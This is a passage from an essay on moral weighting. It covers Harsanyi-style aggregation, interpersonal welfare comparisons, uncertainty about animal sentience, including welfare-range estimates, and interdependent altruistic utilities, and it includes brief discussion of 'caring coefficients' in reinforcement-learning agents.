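*Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) derives this rule by adding an impartiality axiom to the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem. The axiom applies when two people have opposite preferences between two gambles and everyone else is indifferent. If the two preferences are equally strong on the 0-to-1 scale, the gambles are equally good overall.

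Harsanyi's theorem already implies that the observer adds up everyone's utilities with some positive weights. Take two gambles that differ only for Anna and Ben, where switching from the first to the second raises Anna's utility by 0.2 and lowers Ben's by 0.2. By the axiom, the gambles are equally good, so

0.2 × Anna's weight − 0.2 × Ben's weight = 0

and the two weights are equal. The same argument works for any other pair, as long as each person cares about the difference between some two gambles that are the same to everyone else. Karni and Weymark show that one can then mix those gambles to produce the conflict the axiom needs.

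The axiom has a strange result when the only possible outcomes are that Anna keeps the dose or Ben gets it. Each person's best outcome is the other's worst, so both preferences have a strength of 1 and the outcomes tie, even if Ben is in agony and Anna has a sore wrist.

With more outcomes, the range raises a similar problem. Suppose Anna's life can vary only between mild boredom and quiet contentment, while Ben's can vary between agony and rapture. Moving Anna halfway up her range counts for more than moving Ben four tenths of the way up his, even if that would end his agony. (Giving every animal the same range would raise the problem again.)

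Karni and Weymark accept that their method treats people as having equal capacities for well-being "even if they do not". They follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who thought this assumption rested on ethics rather than scientific proof. Assuming equal capacity is reasonable when dividing money among strangers whose feelings nobody can measure, but it is a poor principle for a nurse who has one dose of painkiller and can see which patient is in agony.

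Adding an outcome can also change the ranking of the others, as the new zoo did for Anna and her nephew. Suppose Anna's best outcome is keeping the dose and her worst is giving it to Ben. The dose would take Ben 0.6 of the way from his worst outcome to his best, a cure. Keeping the dose scores 1 and giving it away scores 0.6, so keeping it ranks higher. Then someone offers Anna a holiday, which makes no difference to Ben. If keeping the dose is now only 0.4 of the way from her worst outcome to her best, giving it away ranks higher, by 0.6 to 0.4, although the drug would do each of them just as much good as before. Karni and Weymark regard such reversals as a drawback, and do not claim that their axioms make a compelling case for using the rule.

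### Imagining being someone else

Harsanyi's impartial observer, who has an equal chance of being anyone, puts people's experiences on a common scale by imagining being each person. She has *extended preferences*, which rank being one person in one situation against being another person in another, each with that person's own tastes. Her preferences between gambles measure how far apart these options are. Suppose being Ben without the dose counts as 0 and being Anna with it counts as 10. If the observer is indifferent between being Ben with the dose and a gamble with a 60% chance of being Anna with it and a 40% chance of being Ben without it, then being Ben with the dose counts as 6. Suppose she is also indifferent between that gamble and being Anna without the dose, which then counts as 6 too. The dose is therefore worth 6 to Ben, who goes from 0 to 6, and 4 to Anna, who goes from 6 to 10.

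Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, argues that this exercise can require something impossible. He imagines Sue Dean, a woman born in 1980, who has to compare being Cleopatra with being Shakespeare. Sue could have been a man, a playwright, or rich. But plausibly nobody born in the first century BC could have been Sue, so she could not have had Cleopatra's life and still been herself.

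Adler considers several ways to rescue the exercise:

- Sue could leave out the traits she could not have had. But those traits may affect how well a life goes, and if a person's memories and experiences are also essential to who she is, little of Cleopatra will be left.
- She could think "I am Cleopatra", as an actor might. But people want different things from fiction. Sue may prefer a story in which she is a drug addict who dies violently at 50 to one in which she is a contented accountant who lives to 80, because it is more dramatic.
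- She could forget who she is. But she would then lose knowledge that she needs to form a well-informed preference, such as whether her upbringing has distorted her tastes.
- She could compare only what the two lives feel like from the inside. Adler replies that a man who had all of Shakespeare's experiences but wrote worthless plays would have a worse life than Shakespeare.

The last reply will not persuade someone who thinks only experience matters to welfare. The argument also seems less troubling in the case of Anna and Ben, who live at the same time and have both been in pain. Anna can form a fair idea of what a bad night is like for Ben without settling whether she could have been him.

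Adler's second objection applies even when the exchange is possible. Suppose two people commit the same crime, and one goes to prison while the other escapes. An observer who thinks that criminals deserve punishment might prefer to be the prisoner, although the prisoner is worse off. Her extended preference would then reflect her view of justice rather than the two people's welfare.

### Sympathy in place of empathy

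Adler proposes that the observer use sympathy, which he defines as an attitude of care and concern for someone. Empathy, in his sense, means taking up the other person's point of view, which even a sadist can do. Sue, as the observer, can ask whether, for Cleopatra's sake, she would prefer that Cleopatra die of a snakebite or spend the rest of her life in a Roman prison. She does not have to imagine being Cleopatra, and because she is concerned only for Cleopatra, her views about justice should not affect the answer.

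This works for comparing two outcomes for the same person, but not directly for comparing Anna with Ben, because nobody can be wholly devoted to both of them at once. In such cases, Adler asks the observer to judge who is better off. He thinks she draws on the same ideas about welfare here as when she sympathises with one person, but her sympathy contributes to the comparison only indirectly.

One might object that explaining welfare by judgements about welfare is circular. Adler responds by comparing welfare to the colour red. We can say that an object is red if it looks red to normal observers, and we can find out which objects are red by asking those observers. Similarly, the judgements of well-informed people who are thinking clearly are evidence of who is better off.

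When observers disagree, Adler suggests accepting only the comparisons on which they all agree. If every observer thinks Ben is worse off than Anna, he counts as worse off. If one observer thinks Cara is worse off than Dora and another thinks the reverse, neither counts as worse off, but they don't count as equal. This avoids false precision, though one eccentric observer could block a comparison that everybody else finds obvious.

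Under a weighted sum, Anna needs to know who would gain more from the dose. A judgement about who is better off is not enough, because Ben could be worse off than she is and still gain less from the drug. Adler leaves this problem largely open. He suggests that observers could judge the sizes of gains directly, or that we could measure a person's gains by the gambles observers would choose for that person's sake. He notes that the second method is controversial. An observer might think that two successive improvements in Ben's life were equally large, but prefer that Ben get the first for certain rather than an even chance of both or neither.

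### Do the sums add up welfare?

That difficulty is close to an objection that Sen made to Harsanyi and that John Weymark later set out formally. Suppose Ben is cautious, and is indifferent between a certain welfare of 25 and an even chance of 0 or 100. His choices fit utilities of 0, 5 and 10 for welfare levels of 0, 25 and 100. A welfare of 25 is therefore halfway up the utility scale but only a quarter of the way up the welfare scale. Harsanyi's sum adds up utilities, which represent Ben's preferences but may not measure how well his life goes.

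Weymark also stressed that we do not have to represent preferences by expected utilities. If we square the expected utility of every gamble, the new numbers put Ben's gambles in the same order. The observer's ranking also stays the same, but it now follows the sum of the square roots of the new numbers. Ben's preferences give us no reason to add one set of numbers instead of the other.

In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) reply by starting from the kind of measure Sen thought was missing. They imagine a classical utilitarian who already has comparable figures for everyone's welfare and ranks risk-free outcomes by the total. Their key assumption is that she can extend this ranking to gambles while satisfying the expected-utility axioms and the Pareto principle.

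To see what follows, suppose that Anna is as cautious as Ben, so that each person's utility is the square root of their welfare.

| Outcome | Anna's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Second | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Third | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The utilitarian considers all three outcomes equally good, so by the expected-utility axioms, a coin toss between the first and second must be as good as the third. But Anna and Ben each have an expected utility of 5 from the toss and about 7.07 from the third outcome. Both prefer the third, so by the Pareto principle it is better than the toss, which contradicts the claim that the two are equally good.

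If the key assumption is true, people's utilities cannot differ from their welfare in this way. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove the general result that each person's utilities must match their welfare apart from the choice of unit and zero point, provided that people's welfare can vary independently and some technical conditions hold. Any observer who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions therefore ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare, though the weights may be unequal.

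This answers Sen if we grant the assumption, but someone who thinks that people are cautious about their welfare can instead conclude that the assumption is false. Fleurbaey and Mongin think it would be inconsistent for Harsanyi to reject it, and they know of no other utilitarian who would dismiss it as irrelevant. They give more weight to the doubts of critics who reject the expected-utility axioms for a social observer, or the Pareto principle for gambles. In the example, the utilitarian could say that the coin toss gives Anna and Ben an average welfare of 50 each, the same as in the third outcome, and that their dislike of risk does not make the toss worse for them. Whether she is right depends on whether a person's caution is part of what is good for them or only a fact about how they choose.

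The reply also does not solve the scaling problem, because it starts with welfare figures that are already comparable. The same proof would have applied if the utilitarian had begun with figures twice as large for Ben.

### How exact a comparison Anna needs

To compare Ben's gain with Anna's, we would have to agree on what welfare is and then find evidence that measures it the same way for both. If welfare were only feelings, a hedonimeter might be enough, provided that the same reading meant the same feeling in each person. It would not be enough for someone who thinks that being awake to see his daughter also makes Ben's night better, apart from how he feels. We cannot choose between these views of welfare by proving a theorem, and Karni and Weymark describe their own scale as a normative judgement.

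Anna can often act without settling any of this. With a λ of 0.8, she should give Ben the dose if his gain is more than 5 on a scale where hers is 4. If all reasonable estimates of his gain lie between 5.5 and 9, she should give it to him whichever is correct. If they run from 3 to 9, she needs to find out more. Comparing agony with a sore wrist doesn't require exact measurement. Edgeworth admitted that we cannot count units of pleasure, but thought we could see that there was more in one place and less in another, "and that is enough".

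Rough comparisons are not enough to distinguish a λ of 0.8 from one of 0.7. The first requires a gain to Ben of more than 5 and the second more than about 5.7, and hardly anyone can judge another person's relief that finely. Rough comparisons also give little help when a choice sets one person's agony against a great many small pains. If we can only estimate that the agony is as bad as 500 to 2,000 headaches, we cannot say whether it is worse than 1,000 of them.

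Anna can narrow her estimates of Ben's pain by asking him how bad it is or watching what he gives up to relieve it. She should be careful if she wants the dose herself, because she has a motive to choose the lowest estimate she can defend. A friend who does not need the drug may be a better judge.

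## Weighing beings whose wishes or feelings are uncertain

Suppose Ben is too feverish to tell Anna how bad his pain is, and she isn't sure he would want a drug that makes him drowsy. She thinks there is a 70% chance that he wants relief, in which case the dose would raise his utility by 6, and a 30% chance that his daughter is coming and he wants to stay awake, in which case it would lower his utility by 2. His expected gain is therefore 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 2 = 3.6. With a λ of 0.8, giving him the dose adds 0.8 × 3.6 = 2.88 to Anna's total utility and keeping it adds 4, so she keeps it.

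Anna may be sure that a crab in a cooking pot would want to get out if it felt anything, but not know whether it does. Here too she can multiply the weight of its interest by a probability, in this case the probability that it feels anything, but the crab will never be able to tell her what it wanted, as Ben can tomorrow.

### Caring coefficients

Computer scientists have built the first kind of calculation into artificial agents. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number that its designers attach to what happens. If they reward a robot only for crossing a room quickly, it has no reason to avoid breaking a vase on the way. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, tried to prevent such damage by making the reward depend partly on how other agents would fare afterwards. At the end of its task,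 the program receives

α₁ × own reward + γ × (α₂ × second agent's expected return + α₃ × third agent's expected return + …)

The α's are "caring coefficients", and if α₁ is 1, the others correspond to λ. The discount factor γ works like δ in the harvest game. An agent's return is the total reward it can expect from then on. Since the agent's aims may be uncertain, the program starts with a list of possible value functions, each giving the agent's return under one guess about those aims. It multiplies each return by the probability of that guess and adds the results.

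One variant replaces the sum over agents with the lowest of their weighted returns, so the program gains only by helping whoever would be worst off. The coefficients can have an odd effect here. If two agents expect returns of 10 and 12 and the program doubles the first one's coefficient, their weighted returns become 20 and 12. The second agent is now the lowest, and extra concern for the first has led the program to ignore it. (When the returns are losses, a higher coefficient does give an agent priority.)

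Another variant uses the lowest return among the guesses that have some chance of being right. In Ben's case that would be −2, even if a visit from his daughter were very unlikely.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested these ideas on simple maps divided into squares. In one experiment, two agents each had to make a box, which took wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory. Each lost 1 point per step. When they worked at the same time, the results depended on the first agent's coefficient for the second:

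| Caring coefficient | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

With the lowest coefficients, the first agent left with the key. By returning it, the first agent would lose 1 point and save the second agent 90, so any coefficient above 1/90 was enough to make it do so. With a coefficient above 1, the first agent let the second use the key first, losing 8 points so that the second could gain 8. In a version where the agents took turns, a high coefficient led the first agent to carry in materials that the second could have fetched without losing more points than the first did.

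Concern for one agent could also harm another. In a second example, an agent's shortest route crossed a garden whose owner lost 20 points whenever anyone walked through it. The agent crossed the garden when its coefficient for the owner was 0 and went around when the coefficient was 1. When the coefficient was 10, it spent 50 points on a fence, which forced a third agent to take the long way too.

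These experiments show what a weight does but reveal little about how to handle uncertainty, because the caring agent in the box-making task already had the right account of the other's aims. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they did not work out how to obtain realistic probabilities, and that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales.

Their simplest formula also treats one person who may want either of two things exactly like two people who want different things, even though asking the one person could settle which he wants. Suppose Anna could wait an hour for Ben's fever to drop. If he then says he wants the dose, she gives it to him, for a total utility of 4.8, and otherwise she keeps it, for 4. The average total utility is 0.7 × 4.8 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.56, so waiting is better than keeping the dose without asking, provided that the hour's delay lowers utility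 by less than 0.56.

### Limits that others accept

Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren (2019), in *Empathic Autonomous Agents*, had earlier proposed a rule that uses limits as well as weights. Their agent does what is best for itself as long as everyone affected finds the result acceptable. Otherwise it looks for the acceptable combination of actions with the highest shared utility. In their examples, shared utility is the product of the agents' utilities, which discourages very unequal results.

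Two cars, for instance, reach a bottleneck that only one can enter at a time. If the slow car goes first, it gets a utility of 1 and the fast car gets 0.8. If the fast car goes first, it gets 1 and the slow car gets 0.9. Neither accepts a crash or waiting for ever. In the simplest version of the rule, each car picks its favourite acceptable outcome, in which the other waits, so both drive and crash. A better version uses shared utility, the product of the two cars' utilities, when their plans conflict. The slow car then waits, because the product is 0.9 if the fast car goes first and only 0.8 if the slow car does.

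A limit protects people no matter how much the agent would gain by breaking it. An agent with a caring coefficient will cross the garden if the shortcut is valuable enough, but Kampik and colleagues' agent must go round if the owner finds crossing unacceptable. Anna's refusal to dissolve the dose in Ben's tea is such a limit. But limits alone do not make an agent helpful. If nobody objects when people leave with the key, an agent may do so to save itself 1 point, even though the next one loses 90. Even a small weight does more good here than the limit.

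Kampik and colleagues assume that their agents can observe everything relevant, including what others will accept. Without that assumption, an agent that follows limits must again decide how to act when it is in doubt. If Anna thinks there is a 20% chance that Ben would refuse the drug, she can act as if he had refused or as if he had agreed. She could also give his possible refusal a fifth of its usual force, but that would make it a weight instead of a limit.

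Two later proposals simplify the problem without solving it. *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (Hewson, 2024) suggests training an AI model to maximise the expected rewards of everyone it knows of. The model would estimate what they want by assuming that they resemble itself. Anna made the same assumption when she bought violin lessons for a nephew who wanted cash. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (Butler and Egerstedt, 2025) applies Hamilton's rule to robots, replacing genetic relatedness with the importance of the other robot's task divided by the importance of the robot's own. Unlike relatedness, this ratio can exceed 1. When two simulated robots swap places, the one with the less important task backs away to let the other pass. But the designers supply the importance levels, and the calculation uses the other robot's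 actual destination, so neither robot has to guess the other's goal or its importance.

### Doubt about whether anyone is there

A being is sentient if it can have experiences that are good or bad for it, such as pleasure and pain. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Sebo (2022) says that octopuses are probably sentient but is very unsure about insects. Some mantids keep mating while being eaten, which suggests that they feel little, but flies seem to benefit from human antidepressants. He gives plants and nematodes (tiny worms with a few hundred neurons) a low but non-zero probability of being sentient. He also expects that we will eventually have to treat some artificial systems as sentient.

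*The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (Sebo, 2018) compares three responses to uncertainty about whether a being is sentient. The first permits us to treat the being as non-sentient, the second requires us to treat it as sentient, and the third multiplies the moral value it would have if sentient by the probability that it is. Sebo finds the second and third more plausible than the first. His later chapter also discusses ignoring only "negligible" probabilities.

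Suppose the probability that a crab is sentient is 0.2, that if it is, its capacity for good and bad experience is half a person's, and that boiling would do 10 units of harm to a being with a person's capacity.

| Rule | One crab | 10,000 crabs |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by the probability | 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1 | 10,000 |
| Treat as certainly sentient | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 50,000 |
| Disregard if the probability is below 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

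If the meal is worth 4 to Anna, and she counts the crab's interests equally with her own, she may boil one crab under the first rule but not under the second. If the meal required boiling five crabs, it would be wrong under both rules.

The expected harm of 10,000 units is not a possible outcome. If crabs are alike in this respect, boiling them has a 20% chance of doing 50,000 units of harm and an 80% chance of doing none. Adding more crabs does not make the outcome more predictable, whereas an insurer's losses do become more predictable as it sells more policies.

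The capacity of 0.5 could also enter the calculation twice. According to Sebo, Peter Singer would give an elephant priority over a mouse only because the elephant can suffer more, whereas the philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks that equal suffering also matters more in a being with a higher status. If the crab's status is also 0.5, its expected harm falls from 1 to 0.5.

### Estimating what animals can feel

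The research group Rethink Priorities has tried to replace invented capacities with estimates. It defines an animal's *welfare range* as the difference between the best and worst welfare it can experience at a given moment, and compares this with the human range, which is set at 1. Nobody can measure how intense a crab's pain is, so the researchers started from theories of what pleasure and pain are for, such as helping animals to learn or to choose between options. They then searched the scientific literature on eleven farmed species for about a hundred traits that might indicate such capacities, and combined the results by computer simulation.

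| Species | Median estimate | Interval (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Crabs | 0.023 | 0 to 0.414 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

These figures already account for the probability that the animal is sentient, so multiplying them by that probability would count it twice. The probability is also uncertain. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* gives bees an average probability of sentience of 0.466, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.038 and 0.905.

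To illustrate how to use a welfare range, Rethink Priorities supposes that a hen in a conventional cage is halfway from neutral to her worst possible state, and that a hen in a cage-free barn is a quarter of the way. If her range is a tenth of a person's, moving 40 hens from cages to a barn for a year does as much good as one year of full human health. It would take 12 hens with the median estimate of 0.332, about 5 with the 95th percentile, and 2,000 with the 5th. Someone choosing between a hen charity and a hospital could therefore decide differently depending on which estimate they use.

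The estimates also depend on philosophical assumptions. Rethink Priorities assumes that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter to welfare, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally in any species. It thinks dropping the first assumption might reduce the animals' figures by about two thirds. It calls the estimates placeholders and admits finding it implausible that bees have a larger range than salmon, but knows no non-arbitrary way to correct this. The median of 0.332 for chickens compares the intensity of experiences at a moment, not the value of whole lives, so it does not mean that three chickens are worth one person.

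### Birch's precautions

The philosopher Jonathan Birch prefers to avoid this kind of multiplication. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) describes the approach of his book *The Edge of Sentience*. Birch calls a being a "sentience candidate" if there is a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and enough evidence to identify what might harm the being and design precautions. His candidates include all adult vertebrates, octopuses, most crabs and lobsters, and adult insects. He classes spiders, insect larvae and nematodes as priorities for further research.

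Once a being is a candidate, Birch thinks it is reckless to risk making it suffer without asking which precautions would be proportionate. He wants informed panels of citizens to decide, and to revisit their decisions as evidence changes. A panel might require restaurants to stun crabs before boiling them even if its members disagree about whether the probability that crabs are sentient is 0.2 or 0.6. Birch also does not rank candidates by intelligence. He told 80,000 Hours that sentience gets a being into the "club" of those that matter, and that the club has no "VIP tier".

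Birch's book opens with Kate Bainbridge, a patient whose doctors wrongly assumed she was unconscious and intubated her without sedation for months. He argues that wrongly denying sentience tends to do terrible harm, while wrongly attributing it usually does less harm and is easier to control. Sebo agrees that treating a subject as an object is the worse mistake, but adds that the opposite mistake can divert help from beings that do feel. *Moral Uncertainty and Our Relationships with Unknown Minds* argues that the risks of including too many beings may even outweigh those of including too few.

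Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that caution can support opposite policies. Caution about pain in fish favours banning some kinds of fishing, while caution about people's livelihoods and liberty favours allowing them. The choice of policy therefore depends mostly on what counts as "proportionate", which Birch leaves the panels to decide. Human panels are likely to favour human interests. If panels instead represented each species according to its numbers, its chance of sentience and its degree of sentience, insects might have about a hundred representatives for every human one.

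The vagueness is partly deliberate, since people who disagree about ethics can still agree to stun a crab. It is more of a problem when people would lose a lot from the precaution, because a panel then has to decide how much human loss is justified to prevent a possible pain. Even if the panel doesn't state a number, its decision will imply a range.

### When vast numbers take over

The hundred insect members reflect an estimate of insects' total capacity for pleasure and pain compared with ours. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong put the number of insects at about 10¹⁹. If each has one millionth of a person's capacity, their combined capacity equals that of 10 trillion people, over a thousand times the human population. Even if there is a 10% chance that insects are sentient, their expected total is more than a hundred times ours.

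Microbes are far less likely to be sentient, but there are even more of them. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that bacteria are sentient, that each would have a millionth of a person's capacity, and that death would do 10 units of harm to a being with full capacity. The expected harm is then 10⁻¹⁴ per bacterium. If a course of antibiotics would do Ben 6 units of good and kill 10¹⁵ bacteria, the expected harm is 10, so Anna should leave him ill. Sebo calls this kind of problem "Pascal's bugging", a pun on the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny chance of a vast but finite payoff outweighs every ordinary consideration.

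The problem remains even if a figure like one in a billion is made up and the right figure is unknown. If Anna thinks one in a thousand and one in a million are equally good guesses, their average is about one in two thousand, so the higher guess almost entirely determines the result.

A cut-off would spare Ben. Sebo finds it plausible that he may neglect the microbes in his own body in many cases, though Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think his basis for this is unclear. Any cut-off also creates a jump like the one at Crisp's threshold. With a cut-off of one in a thousand, a trillion worms whose probability of sentience is just above it may dominate a decision, while a trillion just below it count for nothing. And a cut-off low enough to be reasonable would not exclude insects. Rethink Priorities sees no good argument for a probability below 1% for any of the invertebrates it studied,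 including bees and silkworms. For these animals, the result comes from their numbers, not from tiny probabilities.

Sebo accepts in principle what he calls the "rebugnant conclusion", that a large population of ants would be better than a human one if the ants had more pleasure in total and all else were equal. But he gives several reasons why this need not radically change how people live any time soon. Many insects die very young, so their lives may contain more bad than good. People have special ties to each other, know better how to help each other than how to help insects, and must look after themselves to keep helping others. He also recommends policies that benefit both humans and animals, such as ending factory farming.

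These are good reasons not to replace people with ants, but Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that those reasons depend on circumstances. They ask whether people might one day have to live as maintenance workers on a planet covered with computers, if there were a 1% chance that the computers hosted a hundred trillion blissful minds. That makes an expected trillion minds, over a hundred times the number of people now alive. They do not say whether we should accept such conclusions or reject the principles that lead to them.

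The principle most open to doubt is that small harms can add up without limit. Someone who would not leave a person in agony to spare a million others a headache can take the same view of sparing a million ants a slight harm. She can keep the probability of 0.2 in the crab's case and reject only the multiplication by 10,000. She would then compare Ben's 6 with a single crab's 1, however many crabs there were. That would be too strict if the crabs could suffer as badly as Ben, since ignoring their number would repeat Taurek's mistake. It is more reasonable for ants, if the worst that each can feel is slight. Her answer still depends on how much an ant can feel, but a very small probability no longer counts for more merely because there are many ants.

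### A fifth of a sufferer

Multiplying by a probability may also give a being too little weight. A crab with a 0.2 probability of being sentient receives a fifth of the concern that a sentient crab would deserve. But if this crab feels anything, it feels the full 5 units of harm, and Anna has treated it as if it felt 1.

Defenders of expected value can answer that the discount reflects Anna's evidence and is not a judgement of the crab's worth. When Ben's drug had a three-in-four chance of working, she put his expected gain at 4.5, although he would gain either 6 or nothing. That did not insult him, and she would discount her own gains in the same way.

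The comparison is fair for a single decision, but less so for a lifetime of them. Over many nights, the drug would work for Ben about three times in four, so an estimate of 4.5 would be right on average. But a crab's sentience does not vary from one night to the next. If a cook gains 2 from each crab he boils and sets that against a weighted loss of 1, he will go ahead every time. If crabs are sentient, he is wrong every time, because each crab loses 5 and he gains only 2. The same would have happened to Kate Bainbridge if her doctors had put the chance that she was conscious at 20% and weighed her pain accordingly at every procedure.

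Treating the crab as certainly sentient prevents this, but makes conflicts harder to settle. Suppose Anna can spare the crab 5 units of possible pain or spare Ben 4 units of certain pain. If she ignores the probability, she helps the crab, and in four out of five such cases she leaves Ben in pain without sparing the crab any. Sebo proposes considering every being with a non-negligible chance of mattering, while giving priority to those more likely to matter. Shriver, in *The Role of Neuroscience in Precise, Precautionary, and Probabilistic Accounts of Sentience*, favours precaution for basic protections. Anna could combine these approaches by ruling out cruel treatment that is easy to avoid, and using probabilities when she has to choose whom to help.

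*A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals* focuses on the person rather than the weight, arguing that a morally decent person at least notices animals of uncertain sentience and is cautious about how they fare. That would not tell the cook how much weight to give a crab's pain against his 2 units of gain. But if he loses only 0.5 units by stunning the crab, every rule except a cut-off above 0.2 favours stunning, and he may never have done it because it did not occur to him that the crab might feel the water.

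## What happens when concern is mutual, or exploited

A crab will never care about the cook who spares it, but Ben may care about Anna as she cares about him. Each one's happiness then depends partly on the other's. Ben may instead care only about himself and take advantage of Anna's concern for him.

### Two people who care about each other

So far, λ has multiplied Ben's own welfare. But if Anna is glad when Ben is happy, it seems odd for her to ignore the happiness he gets from caring about someone. For this reason, Jamison (2011) argues in *Games with Synergistic Preferences* that such concern should be for the other person's utility, not only for what that person receives. In an example from Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, two altruistic people at dinner may each care about everything that makes the evening good for the other, including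 the other's altruism.

Let *u* be a person's own welfare and *U* their total utility. If Anna puts a weight of *a* on Ben's total utility and he puts a weight of *b* on hers, then

U₁ = u₁ + aU₂

U₂ = u₂ + bU₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives U₁ = u₁ + au₂ + abU₁, so

U₁ = (u₁ + au₂)/(1 − ab)

Suppose the weights a and b are both 0.5 and Ben's own welfare rises by 1. Anna's total utility rises by 0.5, which raises Ben's by another 0.25, which raises hers by another 0.125, and so on. In the end, Ben's total utility rises by 1.33 and Anna's by 0.67. This feedback doesn't affect what Anna does with the dose, because dividing by 1 − ab scales up the utility of all her options equally. She keeps it, as she would with a λ of 0.5.

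If both weights are 1, adding the two equations gives u₁ + u₂ = 0, so no pair of total utilities fits unless the two welfares cancel out. If Anna and Ben each have a welfare of 1, for example, each one's total utility would have to be 1 higher than the other's. The problem doesn't arise if each gives a weight of 1 to the other's *own welfare* instead, since both then have a total utility of 2.

Larger weights can produce a solution that makes no sense. With weights of 2, the formula gives U₁ = −(u₁ + 2u₂)/3, so any gain to either person would leave both worse off. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, quote the economist David Pearce's explanation. If the first person loses 1, the second loses 2, the first then loses another 4, and the losses keep doubling without end. Other systems have several solutions. If each person's utility is the square root of the other's, both could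 be at 0 or both at 1, and the equations don't determine which.

Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, analyses well-behaved systems using the theory of "dominant-diagonal" matrices. There must be some choice of units for everyone's utility that makes each person's weights on other people's total utilities add up to less than 1. Weights of 3 and 0.2 meet this condition, because measuring Ben's utility in units a quarter of the size changes them to 0.75 and 0.8.

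In a large group, this limits each weight severely. Ten siblings who all put the same weight on each other's total utility must keep it below 1/9. Even a weight of 0.1 leads each of them to act as if λ were 0.5 for every sibling's own welfare, because helping one sibling also pleases the other eight. As the weight approaches 1/9, the corresponding λ approaches 1. People can therefore come as close as they like to counting everyone's welfare equally, although they cannot give everyone's total utility the same weight as their own welfare.

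### Counting the same welfare twice

David Bell and Ralph Keeney, whose work Simon and colleagues extend, recommend including only the value each person gets from their own outcomes. This avoids an endless loop in which each person's concern responds to the other's. It also prevents double counting, which can distort a group's decisions even when the equations have a sensible solution.

Suppose Primus puts a weight of 0.5 on his own welfare and 0.5 on the utility of his brother Secundus, who cares only for himself. Adding their utilities gives

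(0.5 × Primus's welfare + 0.5 × Secundus's welfare) + Secundus's welfare

Secundus's welfare has a weight of 1.5 and Primus's has a weight of 0.5. If a dose would do Primus 10 units of good and Secundus 4, giving it to Primus adds 5 to the sum and giving it to Secundus adds 6, so the dose goes to Secundus, the selfish brother.

The effect shrinks but doesn't disappear when everyone cares about everyone else. Suppose four of five siblings add a tenth of each other sibling's total utility to their own welfare, and the most generous one adds a fifth. Summing their total utilities then gives the most generous sibling's welfare about 8% less weight than each of the others'.

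One objection is that this punishes people for being altruistic. The perfectly selfish member of a group gets the most help and gives none, so everyone has a reason to become selfish or pretend to be. Counting only personal preferences would remove that incentive. Someone who wants to satisfy the group's preferences can reply that Primus is partly satisfied when Secundus does well. Caring about Primus includes caring about the people he loves, because their welfare is part of what he wants. On this view, bad incentives are a reason to choose one's tactics carefully, but they do not change what people prefer. The objector may answer that utilitarianism is like a coalition of everyone, and should not offer worse terms to people who already care about its members.

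The reply is right about what pleases Primus, but maximizing the sum would still require him to give up more than he would choose to. By his own weights, keeping the dose is worth 5 and handing it over is worth 2. If the group counts each brother's own welfare equally, Primus gets the dose and can still give it away if he wants to.

Public projects raise the same question. Milgrom (1993), in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?*, argued that a project's benefit is the sum of what it is worth to people privately, excluding their sympathy for each other. Suppose draining Ben's street is worth 10 to him, and the town would charge him 12 for it. Anna has a λ of 0.5, so she values his gain at 5. If the town adds her 5 to his 10, the benefits exceed the cost and the project goes ahead. But Ben loses 2, and Anna loses 1 because her sympathy applies to what he pays as well as what he gains. Counting her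 sympathy on both sides makes the total loss 3 instead of 2, but the verdict is the same as if the town had ignored it.

The economist Michael Hanemann objected that a value based on altruism is as legitimate as any other. His objection has more force if Anna cares about something narrower than Ben's welfare. If she wants Ben to have a dry house even if he would rather spend the money on something else, his bill does not offset her concern. The town has to decide whether her wishes about his life are a benefit it should pay for.

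### How altruists can fail each other

Mutual concern reliably leads to good results in some situations. Ray and Vohra study groups in which each person's choices affect others only by changing the chooser's own happiness. They assume that the equations for total utility are well behaved, both for the whole group and for every smaller group when the others' utilities stay fixed, and that a small change in one person's utility never causes a sudden jump in another's. They prove that, under these assumptions, if nobody can do better by changing only their own choice, no other outcome is better for someone and worse for no one. This is roughly because when Anna is doing what is best for her, a small change in her behaviour hardly alters her total utility, so it hardly affects anyone who cares about her.

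The result also holds for people who hate each other, as long as they don't hate too strongly. In an example that Ray and Vohra credit to Bergstrom, Hatfield and McCoy each enjoy whiskey but subtract twice the other's total utility from their own. Solving the equations shows that drinking a full measure lowers the drinker's own utility by 1/3 and raises his enemy's by 2/3. Both abstain and get 0, although each would get 1/3 if both drank. If each subtracted only half the other's utility, both would drink.

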